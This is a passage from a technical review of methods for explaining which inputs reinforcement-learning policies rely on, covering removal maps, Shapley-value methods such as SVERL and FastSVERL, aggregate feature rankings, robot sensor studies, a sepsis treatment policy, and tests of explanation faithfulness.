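Blurring has the same problem. Huber and colleagues found that maps made with black patches did well when the test also replaced pixels with black, but badly when it replaced them with random colours. Maps made with grey patches or blurs showed roughly the opposite pattern. They conclude that a user has to decide which kind of change is meaningful for the task and choose the replacement to match.

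Masking an object with the background colour is often more realistic, since it can produce a screen without the object. It fails for objects that the game always contains. Puri and colleagues give the paddle in Pong and the king in chess as examples, and they do not let their program remove kings.

They also point out that removing things cannot reveal the importance of something already absent, such as an empty square through which a piece can move. Similarly, the warning light is off in the far state, so replacing its value with "off" changes nothing and the light scores 0, although switching it on would make policy B brake.

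Another remedy is to train the network with missing inputs from the start, so that it learns to treat a blank as missing rather than as an ordinary zero. Covert and colleagues list a method that does this. Blanks are then no longer off-distribution, but the training produces a new policy, which may depend on the inputs differently from the policy someone wanted to explain. For an existing policy, it is safer to try several replacements and trust a ranking only if it holds across them.

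### The cost of a map

A gradient map takes one backward pass through the network, whereas a removal map takes a separate run of the policy for every patch. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* uses frames of 80 × 80 pixels and scores only every fifth pixel in each direction, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames instead of 6,400. Even so, three recorded episodes of 2,000 frames apiece require about 1.5 million runs. Masking objects takes fewer runs. Iyer and colleagues count 2k runs for k objects, but k + 1 are enough if the program saves the result for the unaltered frame.

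Larger patches make a map faster to compute but less detailed. On the graphics card that Huber and colleagues used, a map took about 11 seconds with single black pixels and 2.8 seconds with 2 × 2 patches. With blurred circles, it took about 23 seconds at a radius of 1 pixel and 0.3 seconds at a radius of 10. This computing time is one reason why *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses layer-wise relevance propagation for its main results and removal maps as a cross-check.

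### Inputs that stand in for each other

Removing one input at a time fails to measure an input's importance when another input carries the same information. In the near state, either of two inputs is enough to make policy B brake, so removing only one of them doesn't change the action.

| Hidden from policy B | Distance used | Light used | Action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | on | brakes | |
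| Distance | 16 | on | brakes | 0 |
| Light | 4 | off | brakes | 0 |
| Both | 16 | off | drives on | 1 |

Each input scores 0, which would normally mean that the policy ignores it, but together they completely determine the action. A better replacement value does not solve this redundancy problem, because the remaining input is enough to make the car brake whatever value replaces the hidden one.

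In the far state, scoring the inputs separately overstates their effect instead. The car drives on only because the obstacle is far and the light is off, so changing either input to its near-state value makes the car brake. Changing both has the same effect as changing one, so the two separate scores add up to twice the joint effect.

Measuring logits instead of actions sometimes helps. For the smooth version of policy B, with braking probability sigmoid(2(10 − d) + 20w), the difference between the logits is 32 in the near state. Hiding the distance lowers it by 24 and hiding the light lowers it by 20, so both inputs show up. But this works only because the two contributions are simply added together before the final step. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a small network in which the overlap arises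 earlier. It computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − i₁ − i₂)

A unit can output 1 when both of its inputs are 1 and still output 1 if either input drops to 0. Its gradient is also zero when both inputs are 1. If a policy has such a unit in an inner layer, hiding either input alone could leave the policy's logits unchanged.

The inputs of real policies are often redundant. Neighbouring pixels show parts of the same object, successive frames repeat most of the scene, and a robot's joint velocities can be computed from its recent joint positions. The dim ball in Pong may be another example, with the policy's memory making up for the blurred frame. Hiding a whole patch or object accounts for redundancy among its own pixels, but not for a second object elsewhere on the screen that gives the same information.

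Hiding inputs in pairs would show that policy B depends on distance and light. But 256 patches form 32,640 pairs, and if any one of three inputs can replace the other two, all three would still score zero. Detecting every possible overlap requires hiding every subset of the inputs, and a robot policy with 64 input numbers has about 18 billion billion subsets.

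## Dividing credit among inputs with Shapley values

In the near state, hiding either the distance or the light from policy B leaves the car braking, so removing one input at a time gives both a score of zero. In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a method for dividing a joint payoff among cooperating players that handles this kind of overlap. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the joint payoff rises when they join. A player's Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible joining order.

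Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 seats, in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a bill, so removing a single party never changes the result. But if the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always creates the majority, and each party is second in a third of the possible orders. Each party therefore has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with two seats.

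For a policy, the players are the state variables and the payoff v(C) is the policy's output when only the inputs in the set C are visible. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum runs over every set C that leaves out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

Suppose hidden inputs take their far-state values, as in the removal example. In the near state, policy B then brakes unless both inputs are hidden. If distance is revealed first, it gets a credit of 1 and the light gets 0. If the light is revealed first, the credits are reversed, so each input averages 0.5. The two averages add up to the joint effect, unlike the separate removal scores.

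### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only his formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the payoff with all inputs visible minus the payoff with none visible.
- Linearity: if a payoff is a weighted sum of two others, each input's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits for those two.
- Symmetry: two inputs get equal credit if they always add the same amount, whichever other inputs are visible.
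- Nullity: an input gets no credit if it never changes the payoff, whichever other inputs are visible.

Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues describe it as a consequence of them. Splitting the total equally among all inputs satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry but violates nullity, because it gives credit to inputs that do nothing.

Other sets of axioms lead to other divisions. Banzhaf values, for instance, average a player's contribution over all subsets of the other players instead of over all orders. In the parliament example, each party gets 1/2, so the credits add up to 1.5, although the total to be divided is 1.

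### Three payoffs for one policy

Shapley values require specifying how the agent would act when some inputs are missing. Beechey and colleagues introduced SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) in 2023 and extended it in 2025. SVERL does this for three payoffs: the probability of an action, the expected return, and a prediction of that return.

To explain an action, SVERL looks at all the states the policy visits that share the visible values, and averages the action's probability over them, weighting each state by how often the policy visits it:

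v(C) = E[π(a | S) | S_C = s_C]

Here s_C stands for the visible values. This average has the smallest expected squared difference from the original policy's probabilities of any rule that uses only the visible inputs. Beechey and colleagues also considered training a new policy on fewer inputs, but a new policy might behave very differently from the one they want to explain. When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a joint, the payoff is the policy's average action instead of a probability.

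To explain the expected return from a state, SVERL changes the agent's behaviour only in that state. Whenever the agent visits it, the agent uses the average above to choose an action from the visible inputs alone. In every other state, the agent sees all its inputs and follows its usual policy. Any change in return must therefore come from the information hidden in that one state.

In the road-sign example, the direction on the first sign gets positive credit for the right turn but none for the return, because the return is the same whichever direction the sign shows.

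True information can even get negative credit. In a small grid where the agent takes the shortest route to a goal, Beechey and colleagues explain the return from a square where the right move is north. With both coordinates hidden, the agent goes north with probability 6/7, because north is the right move in most of the states it visits. If only the y-coordinate is visible, the probability falls to 2/3, because another square in the same row requires a move east. The y-coordinate gets a credit of about −0.17, and the x-coordinate gets about 0.33.

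The one-state rule separates the effects of different states, but it can make an input look unimportant when the agent needs it continuously. A walking robot may easily recover from one step taken without its balance sensor, so the sensor gets little credit for the return in any single state, even though losing it permanently could make the robot fall.

To explain a prediction, SVERL keeps the agent's behaviour fixed and averages the predicted return over the visited states that share the visible values. The resulting credits can differ sharply from those for the actual return. When two perfect players play noughts and crosses, every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is the same in every state and no square gets credit for it. But in a position where the agent has to block a winning line, the opponent's two marks get the most credit for the actual return, because an agent that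 couldn't see them might fail to block.

Several earlier studies applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to a value function, so their results explain the function's predictions rather than the agent's behaviour.

### Conditional and marginal averages

SVERL's average is a form of conditional sampling. The alternative, marginal averaging, draws the hidden values from all visited states, whether or not they fit the visible values. The table shows both averages for the braking car in the near state, with policy A's probabilities rounded to 0 and 1.

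| | Conditional, policies A and B | Marginal, policy A | Marginal, policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking probability, nothing visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only distance visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only light visible | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both visible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Credit for distance** | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Credit for light** | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Under conditional averaging, knowing that the light is on raises the braking probability from 0.5 to 1 even for policy A, because the light is on only when an obstacle is near. If the distance is already known, the light adds nothing. The light's average contribution is therefore ½(0.5) + ½(0) = 0.25, and the same calculation gives 0.25 for the distance.

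The two policies get identical conditional credits because the calculation uses only their actions in states that occur. The same is true of any two policies that act alike in every state they visit. For example, the 82 taxi-driving networks that behaved identically would all get the same conditional Shapley values for their chosen actions, although some of them failed when given more jobs.

Marginal averaging distinguishes policies A and B, but only by running them on the two combinations that never occur. Suppose a policy acts like policy B except that it brakes with probability q when the obstacle is far and the light is on. The light's marginal credit is then q/4. In a trained network, q could be almost any value, because training never included that combination.

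Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional form partly because they consider a policy's response to an invalid state uninterpretable. Supporters of marginal averaging answer that it always gives zero credit to an input the model does not use. Beechey and colleagues reply that this guarantee has little practical value because neural networks tend to use every available input to some degree.

That reply does not account for the difference between slight and heavy use. Suppose policy A's braking probability were sigmoid(2(10 − d) + 0.01w), giving the light a tiny effect. The light's marginal credit would stay close to zero, but its conditional credit would still be 0.25, the same as in policy B. Marginal values are therefore the better guide to which inputs the policy responds to, although they need a check on whether the unusual combinations could occur. Some could, because a faulty warning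 light might come on when the road is clear.

### What the axioms leave open

Beechey and colleagues use the axioms to justify SVERL's explanations, which they call uniquely determined. The credits are unique once someone has chosen the payoff v(C), but the axioms don't determine that choice. For the near state, different payoffs give three different sets of credits.

| Values used for hidden inputs | Policy A: distance, light | Policy B: distance, light |
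|---|---|---|
| Those of the far state | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Marginal average | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Conditional average | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms. Nullity guarantees zero credit only for inputs that never change the payoff. Under conditional averaging, the light changes policy A's payoff even though the policy doesn't use it, so nullity does not apply. Beechey and colleagues accept that the choice of payoff may depend on the user, and stress that users need to understand the assumptions behind it. That choice needs a separate justification, because the proof of uniqueness doesn't provide one.

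The axioms can also be disputed. If the obstacle switches the light on, one could give all the shared credit to the obstacle's distance, because it is the source of the information. Beechey and colleagues mention a causal variant of Shapley values that works this way. If we count only the orders in which distance comes first, distance gets a conditional credit of 0.5 and the light gets 0. These credits describe policy A well, but policy B gets the same credits even though the light alone can make the car brake under that policy.

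Even with a well-chosen payoff, Shapley values don't show whether either input is enough or both are necessary, because they average over orders. Policy C, for example, brakes only if the obstacle is near and the light is on. With marginal averaging, its braking probability in the near state is 0.5 when one input or neither is visible, and 1 when both are. Each input gets 0.25, as in policy B. But if the bulb failed, policy B would still brake for a near obstacle, while policy C would hit it.

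People can also find convincing interpretations of incorrect Shapley values. In the 2023 version of their work, Beechey and colleagues accidentally swapped the contributions of the x- and y-coordinates in a taxi game, then interpreted the swapped values. They corrected the error in the 2025 version and attributed the misreading to looking at only some of the terms in the Shapley sum. They now recommend treating an interpretation as a hypothesis to test. In the puzzle game Minesweeper, for instance, unopened squares that hid mines contributed negatively to the return, possibly because seeing an unopened square made the agent more likely to open it. To test this explanation, they computed each square's contribution to the probability of opening that square and found that it was positive.

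### Learning the values with neural networks

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the payoff for every subset of inputs, and each payoff is an average over the states. The Minesweeper agent has 16 inputs, which give 65,536 subsets, and about 175,000 states. Beechey and colleagues describe this as about the limit for exact calculation.

A common shortcut is to sample random orders of the inputs and average each input's contributions, but this must be repeated for every state. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) introduces FastSVERL, which instead trains neural networks to estimate the Shapley values for all states. FastSVERL uses two networks to explain actions.

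One network estimates the payoffs. It is trained to predict the policy's action probability in the full state from a copy in which a special value replaces a random set of inputs. Several states can look the same once those inputs are replaced, so the squared error is smallest when the network predicts the average of their action probabilities. This average is the conditional payoff in SVERL.

The other network takes a state and an action and outputs a credit for every input in a single pass. Training adjusts these credits so that, for random sets of visible inputs, they add up as closely as possible to the change in payoff:

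loss = E[ ( v(C) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈C} φ̂ᵢ )² ]

Here v(∅) is the payoff with nothing visible and φ̂ᵢ is the estimated credit. The Shapley values are the unique solution if training draws the sets with the right frequencies and all the credits have to add up to the full change in payoff. FastSVERL enforces this total afterwards by dividing any remaining difference equally among the inputs. This restores efficiency but can break nullity, because an input that the network correctly scored at zero also gets a share of the difference.

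Explaining returns takes more work, because every combination of a state and a visible set defines a slightly different policy. FastSVERL trains one value network that receives both the state to explain and the visible set as extra inputs. It can train this network on the agent's old training data or collect new data. In the experiments, the network learned faster from old data, but this works only if the old data covers the relevant states.

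Beechey and Şimşek tested accuracy on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 inputs and 53 states, which is small enough for exact calculation. The mean squared errors fell below 0.01 for the action payoffs, the return payoffs and the return credits. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical deviation of 0.1, which would matter for credits the size of those in the braking example. Networks trained on estimated payoffs were also less accurate than networks trained on exact ones, so errors accumulated.

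In a grid world with adjustable dimensions, the number of training updates needed to reach a fixed error grew with the number of states, but changed little when inputs were added and the number of states stayed fixed. Exact calculation scales much worse with the number of inputs, because each extra input doubles the number of subsets.

The largest Mastermind game had 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states. Its payoff network for actions settled after about 1.2 million updates and its credit network after about 0.7 million. Both counts were roughly the same as in a game with 43 million states. But nobody can compute the true values for games this large. The credit network's low final loss shows that it matched the estimated payoffs, which may be wrong.

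Beechey and Şimşek also show one board from the largest game. The recent guesses, which were enough to work out the remaining possibilities, got the most credit, and the unused rows got neutral credit. Beechey and Şimşek take the neutral scores as a sign that the estimates respect nullity. The scores look sensible, but they are weak evidence of accuracy because blank rows can matter. In an exact calculation for a smaller game, the blank bottom row got large credit for the opening guess because it showed that the game had just begun.

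Explanations also have to be updated as the policy learns. When the explanation networks got one or two updates for each update of the agent, their errors rose sharply as the agent improved. With 10 or 50 updates, the errors stayed fairly low. If the agent can no longer collect new data, FastSVERL can reweight old data to resemble the current policy's experience. This reduced the error in Mastermind, though fresh data gave better results.

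A simpler variant replaces the payoff network with a noisy estimate of the payoff, which is the policy's output at one randomly drawn visited state that matches the visible inputs. For action credits in the small Mastermind game, this halved the total training time and matched the accuracy of training with exact payoffs. The variant relies on exact matches, so it suits games with discrete states. A robot may never record the same joint angle twice, so applying the method there would require a learned model of which input values occur together. Beechey and Şimşek name the distribution of continuous states as a key unsolved problem, and they haven't tested whether the explanations help people.

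### Policies with many actions

A policy with 18 actions has 18 sets of Shapley values in every state, one for the probability of each action. The probabilities always add up to 1, so by linearity each input's Shapley values add up to 0 across the actions, which means an input that makes one action more likely has to make others less likely.

Counterfactual Shapley values address the more specific question of why the agent chose one action rather than another. The payoff is the difference between the chosen action and an alternative, or the average difference over several alternatives. Because Shapley values are linear, an input's credit for the difference is its credit for the chosen action minus its credit for the alternative.

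The effect appears in an example where Beechey and colleagues explain single actions. An agent walks clockwise around four squares, each with a number and a colour. It moves north in square 3 and west in square 4, the only two green squares.

| Credit in square 3 | Number | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Moving north | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Moving west | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| Moving north rather than west | 1 | 0 |

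The colour has positive credit for moving north, but it has the same credit for moving west, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Subtracting one action's credits from the other's removes the effects they share, as SARFA's specificity term does. The result still depends on how the payoff treats hidden inputs.

*ReShap* applies Shapley values to Atari games with 9 and 18 actions. Exact calculation over thousands of pixels is impossible, so a neural network first compresses each stack of frames into 16 numbers. The Shapley values measure how much each number contributes to the policy's decisions. But the numbers have no explicit meaning, so a player who learns that "feature 13" matters still knows little about what on the screen influenced the agent.

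The results are easier to interpret in LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight physical variables, including its position, speed and angle. Vertical speed had the largest Shapley values under all three learning algorithms tested, which makes sense because the task requires a soft landing. In both Atari games, one algorithm produced a policy that always took the same action. Its Shapley values were negligible, as expected when the inputs don't affect the action.

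For deterministic policies, though, the formula in *ReShap* averages the numbers that label the actions. In LunarLander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. If the policy fires the left engine in half of the matching states and the right engine in the other half, the average is 2, the label for the main engine. Beechey and colleagues use action probabilities partly to avoid meaningless averages like this. *ReShap* also uses action probabilities when the policy outputs them.

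*ReShap* also trains simple models to imitate each policy. In the 18-action game RoadRunner, decision trees achieved 98.9% and 102.7% of the original return for the two policies that used more than one action. These results do not validate the Shapley values, because the trees are trained only on the policy's states and actions. The accompanying study with 50 people does not validate the values either, because it tested whether participants could follow a decision tree.

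### Shapley values as a training signal

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use Shapley values to change how an agent learns. Their method, RSA2C, chooses actions by comparing the current state with a set of stored states. The similarity of states s and s′ is

κ(s, s′) = exp(−½ Σᵢ φᵢ (sᵢ − s′ᵢ)²)

where φᵢ is the importance of variable i, with a small minimum to keep it above zero. Two states that differ in an important variable therefore count as less similar than two states that differ by the same amount in an unimportant one. The agent recalculates the weights as it learns.

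RSA2C has two versions. According to the equations, RSA2C-KME uses marginal averages and RSA2C-CME uses conditional ones, although the abstract reverses the labels. The table gives average returns over 10 runs of a task where the agent must swing up a pendulum and balance it. Returns closer to zero are better, and the noise is random error added to the state.

| Method | No noise | Noise variance 0.01 |
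|---|---|---|
| RSA2C-KME | −139.8 | −153.4 |
| RSA2C-CME | −141.9 | −154.6 |
| Same method, equal weights | −693.1 | −762.0 |
| Same method, no Shapley weights | −719.0 | −784.7 |
| SAC, a standard neural-network method | −160.5 | −155.3 |

Weighting the variables clearly helped this type of agent. The advantage over SAC is much less certain, since returns varied between runs by about 26 for the two RSA2C versions and 41 for SAC. The gap also almost disappeared with noise. SAC reached the target performance in 213 seconds, compared with 610 for RSA2C-KME, though SAC ran on a graphics card and RSA2C on an ordinary processor. On Ant, a harder task with a four-legged robot, RSA2C-KME took 508 seconds and SAC took more than 10,000.

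The better returns don't show that the Shapley values correctly describe what the policy uses. Li and colleagues compute them from the estimated value of a state, so the Shapley values explain that estimate rather than an action. The comparison includes equal weights and no weights, but not weights from a measure that takes less computation, such as the average gradient. Any measure that gave more weight to the pendulum's most useful variables might have produced a similar gain.

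## Ranking state variables over a policy's whole behaviour

Gradients, removal scores and Shapley values describe one decision at a time. A designer who wants to leave a sensor off a robot needs a ranking that covers all the states the policy visits. There are four common ways to produce such a ranking when the inputs are named variables, such as a pressure or a joint angle.

**Averaging** computes a local attribution φᵢ in N states and takes the mean of its absolute value:

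Mᵢ = (1/N) Σₜ |φᵢ(sₜ)|

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes how practitioners average the absolute Shapley values for each variable and then discard the variables with small averages. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative credits from cancelling.

**Permutation importance** shuffles one variable's recorded values across the states and leaves the other variables unchanged. The score is the share of actions that change, or the resulting fall in performance.

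**Cutting** sets to zero every weight that connects the variable to the first layer of the trained network. This has exactly the same effect as feeding the network a constant zero. (Other methods prune weights repeatedly during training until whole inputs drop out, which produces a different policy.)

**Retraining** trains a new policy without the variable and compares its performance with the original's.

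The table applies all four to the braking car. Averaging uses marginal Shapley values, and cutting uses the smooth version of policy B.

| Measure | Policy A: distance, light | Policy B: distance, light |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute Shapley value | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Share of actions changed by shuffling | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Share of actions changed by cutting | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Performance lost after retraining | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

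Cutting misses policy B's use of the light because zero means "off", and the car still brakes for near obstacles when the light is off. Retraining gives zero everywhere because a new policy can drive equally well on either input alone. Unlike averaging, shuffling and cutting, which describe an existing policy, retraining describes the task, so its results are the same for policies A and B.

### Shuffling correlated variables

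In linear regression, shuffling a variable and retraining without it can give very different measures of its importance. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that shuffling a variable with coefficient β raises the mean squared error by 2β² times the variable's variance, on average, regardless of its correlation with the other variables. Refitting the model without the variable raises the error by only β² times the variance that the other variables cannot predict, because their coefficients adjust to make up for the rest.

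For example, suppose a model has two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, and each has a variance of 1 and a coefficient of 1. Shuffling either input raises the error by 2, but refitting without it raises the error by only 0.19. The results differ because the fitted model relies heavily on both inputs, while a new model could do nearly as well with only one.

Shuffling also produces combinations of values that never occur, such as a far obstacle with the warning light on. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, consider unrestricted shuffling flawed for this reason and propose alternatives that reduce or eliminate the problem, some of them conditional. A simple conditional method would shuffle the car's distance only among states with the same light setting. But then the distance never changes, so it scores zero in both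 policies, and so does the light. Conditional shuffling avoids combinations that never occur, but it misses policy B's use of the light and, like conditional Shapley values, gives policies A and B identical scores.

### Gradients and Shapley values for air compressors

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* compares two averages on the same policies. These policies control one or three industrial air compressors using the tank pressure, a demand forecast and the compressors' current output levels. On one representative day of factory data, a learned policy used about 4% less energy than the installed controller.

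The study averaged absolute gradients over 800 randomly generated states and absolute SHAP values over 120. Pressure ranked first by both measures in all four set-ups, which differed in the number of compressors and the length of the forecast. The second-ranked variable differed between the measures in the set-up with three compressors and three forecast values. SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the first forecast value, while gradients ranked that forecast value above every compressor level.

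Gradients also put pressure further ahead of the other inputs than SHAP did, which may be partly because the inputs had different scales. In one set-up, normalised pressure ranged from about −0.3 to 0.3 and the forecast from 0 to 1. A gradient measures the effect per unit, and one unit is more than pressure's whole range. SHAP values reflect only the differences that occur among the sampled states.

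The compressor levels had little influence on average, but the SHAP values explain the sum of all the compressors' settings, so they assign no importance to an input that shifts work between compressors without changing the total. The use of random states is another weakness, because a state the policy would never reach can count as much as one it reaches often.

After only five training iterations, a compressor level ranked first and pressure played a minor role. The study calls this ranking incorrect and concludes that attributions are informative only for a competent policy. But the ranking may have accurately described the network, since a barely trained network could well respond most to an input that is a poor guide to the right action.

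### Variables that matter rarely

Averaging importance over all steps can give a low rank to a variable that matters only in emergencies. Suppose the car also has a pedestrian sensor that changes the braking probability from 0 to 1 in one step out of 10,000. Its average importance is 0.0001. A speed reading that shifts the probability by 0.01 in every step has an average importance of 0.01, which is 100 times as high, so a designer who dropped the lower-ranked input would remove the pedestrian sensor.

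*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* sets a stricter standard, under which a variable is safe to discard if it does not influence the output anywhere in the data. The pedestrian sensor does not meet this standard, even though its average attribution is tiny. Reporting each variable's largest attribution next to its mean would also reveal the sensor's influence.

Another option is to measure the loss of return, which gives more weight to changes with serious consequences. This works only if the test includes the emergency, and a test of 1,000 steps has about a 90% chance of containing no pedestrian.

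### Choosing sensors for a four-legged robot

Yu and colleagues used both averaging and retraining for their simulated four-legged robot. They scored the inputs with integrated gradients, using a baseline of zero for every input and 25 steps along the path. They then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, added them up, and converted the totals for the nine kinds of feedback into percentages.

Joint positions, gravity direction, and the body's linear and angular velocities ranked highest for getting up, trotting and bounding. For trotting and bounding, the same four also ranked highest on rough ground with bumps of up to 3 cm and at gait frequencies of 1, 2 and 5 strides per second. Foot positions, foot contact, the body's position, joint torques and joint velocities ranked lower.

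Individual joints also differed in importance. In trotting, the rear hip joints scored highly, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the rear legs doing more of the pushing. In bounding, the front knees mattered more than the rear knees because they absorb the landing.

The zero baseline may have affected these results. Integrated gradients multiplies an input's average gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so a joint that swings further from zero tends to score higher. The gravity direction is a vector of length 1, so it can never be zero, and at least one of its components is always well away from the baseline.

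The percentages also exclude a clock signal that indicates the position in the stride to the trotting and bounding policies. When Yu and colleagues included it, it accounted for 28% of the total importance in trotting and 38% in bounding, more than any single kind of feedback. The top four kinds of feedback, which together have about 80% of the importance when the clock signal is excluded, would then have roughly 58% in trotting and 50% in bounding.

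Retraining checks the ranking without relying on the baseline. The new policies received only some of the top-ranked feedback, plus the clock for trotting and bounding.

| Skill | Feedback kept | Performance relative to all nine kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up | Joint positions, gravity direction | 94.7% |
| Trotting | Joint positions, gravity direction, linear velocity | 99.1% |
| Bounding | Joint positions, gravity direction, linear and angular velocity | 93.7% |

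Each percentage averages five measures of performance, which for trotting and bounding are joint torque, forward speed, heading, body height and body orientation. The robot also learned two new gaits, pacing at 0.46 metres per second and galloping at 1.57, with the same four kinds of feedback as for bounding.

Policies trained only on the five low-ranked kinds barely moved forward. Their heading accuracy was 57.3% of the full policies' in both gaits, on a scale where random directions would average 50%. This shows that trotting and bounding require something in the top-ranked group, but it doesn't show which member.

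The policy can do without some low-ranked inputs because other inputs contain the same information. For example, foot positions relative to the body can be calculated from the joint positions. A low rank for foot positions therefore doesn't mean that the robot can walk without information about where its feet are.

Later work shows that a variable's importance depends on the task and the remaining inputs. *Blind Dexterity* (2026) trained humanoid robots to walk without an inertial sensor, which normally supplies the gravity direction and angular velocity. The joint sensors were enough, because a foot on the ground reveals the ground's orientation relative to the body. Removing the previous action as well made the robots much worse at following commands. A robot lying on its back has no feet on the ground to reveal the ground's orientation, so the walking result does not contradict the importance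 of gravity direction for getting up.

*Acrobotics* (2025) trained policies for four-legged robots crossing obstacle courses, with one kind of input set to zero throughout. Linear velocity, joint positions and the previous action mattered most, which partly agrees with Yu and colleagues. Removing foot contact also made a statistically significant difference, although foot contact had ranked low for trotting and bounding. Obstacles may make contact harder to predict from the other inputs. The comparison stopped after 5,000 training iterations, so some of the difference could reflect slower learning.

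Leaving out one kind of information can greatly reduce a policy's performance. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) studied a humanoid balancing on one leg. Its rate of perfect success fell from 98.9% to 55.6% without information about its centre of mass. Providing the position of the centre of mass but not its velocity raised the rate only to 66.7%. These figures come from single training runs, so the variation between random starts is unknown.

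### Errors that compound

Shuffling or cutting a variable on recorded states shows which actions would change, but not what would happen next. Suppose cutting a variable changes 1% of the actions, independently at each step. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one changed action is 87%. The agent may then enter states that the original policy never visited, where the missing variable could matter much more. It could also recover immediately, with little effect on the return.

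Running the altered policy captures both possibilities. *SENSE-STEP* (2026) did this with a soft four-legged robot by replacing its inertial and ground-force signals with random noise, which significantly reduced its performance. The experiment replaced both signals together, so their separate effects are unknown. Beechey and colleagues' one-state rule for explaining returns leaves out compounding errors.

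### Verifying a sepsis treatment policy

If the environment is described by a known table of probabilities, a program can calculate the exact effect of removing an input instead of estimating it from test runs. Gross does this for the sepsis policy with COOL-MC, a tool that combines reinforcement learning with model checking, which automatically verifies a system's mathematical properties.

The model has 716 patient conditions and 25 treatments, which combine five levels of intravenous fluid with five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. Once a policy has fixed the treatment for each condition, the only remaining uncertainty is how the patient responds. The result is a Markov chain, in which each state leads to the next with known probabilities. The probability of survival p(s) from state s satisfies

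p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) p(s′)

where p is 1 for survival and 0 for death. COOL-MC builds the chain by following the policy from the initial state, and a model checker called Storm calculates the probability.

Gross illustrates the calculation with a small model. In the first condition, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second condition with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the second condition with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. From the second condition, the patient survives with probability 0.8. The chance of survival is therefore 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 with treatment A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 with treatment B. If cutting an input made the policy switch from A to B, the chance of survival would fall by 0.54.

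In the full model, the trained policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible. Gross cut each of the 47 inputs in turn, rebuilt the chain and recalculated survival. Cutting the total fluid dose from the previous four hours caused the largest fall. Gross plots the falls without giving their values, but none can exceed 0.242, because even the worst possible policy has a survival probability of 0.633.

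Permutation importance also identified the previous fluid dose as the top variable, ranking it first in 93.4% of states. Gross calculated that a patient is certain to reach such a state, but this adds little because the dose ranks first in nearly all states.

The agreement between cutting and shuffling is good evidence that the policy uses the previous dose. It is weaker evidence for Gross's conclusion that the policy relies on dosing history rather than on the patient's condition. Vital signs, blood tests and organ-failure scores contain overlapping information, so when one is cut or shuffled, the policy may be able to rely on the others. Cutting all the inputs that describe the patient's condition at once would be a better test.

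The altered inputs can also be unrealistic, even though the calculation is exact. The policy was trained on only 716 distinct patient descriptions, so shuffling one of the 47 values will usually produce a description it has never received. Cutting the dose feeds the network a zero. If the inputs are raw measurements, a zero means that the patient has had no fluid, not that the dose is unknown.

Gross did not train a policy without the previous dose as an input, so the treatment task may not require it. The trained policy began as a copy of an optimal one, and during further training a safety mechanism replaced any suboptimal treatment with an optimal one. Another policy might achieve the same survival by relying on the patient's condition. Gross suggests retraining with a different loss function to reduce reliance on the previous dose.

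## Testing whether an explanation is faithful, and whether it helps people

Two methods can rank the same policy's inputs differently, as gradients and SHAP values did for the air compressors, so people need a way to tell which to trust. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the policy uses. It is plausible if it looks right to a person, and useful if it helps someone with a task, such as predicting the agent's next action or finding a bug.

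An explanation can have any one of these qualities without the other two. Suppose a car with a camera brakes whenever a warning light is on and ignores the obstacle ahead:

- A printout of every weight in the car's network is faithful, but it looks meaningless and helps nobody.
- A heatmap that marks the obstacle is plausible, but it is wrong about this policy and would mislead an engineer who wants to know whether the car is safe with a broken bulb.
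- A heatmap that marks an empty patch of sky is neither faithful nor plausible, but it would be useful if it led the engineer to inspect the camera and find a cracked lens.

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to test, because nobody knows exactly what a large network uses. Researchers check for properties that a faithful explanation should have, or build test cases where they already know part of what the network uses.

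### Randomising the network's weights

An explanation of a policy should depend on what the policy has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for this in image classifiers in 2018, and Huber and colleagues later applied it to game-playing agents. The check replaces the learned weights in the network's output layer with random numbers and draws a new saliency map for the same state. It then randomises the next layer too, draws another map, and continues back towards the input. The maps should soon look nothing like the original. If they barely change, the saliency method may be tracing shapes in the picture instead of explaining the network.

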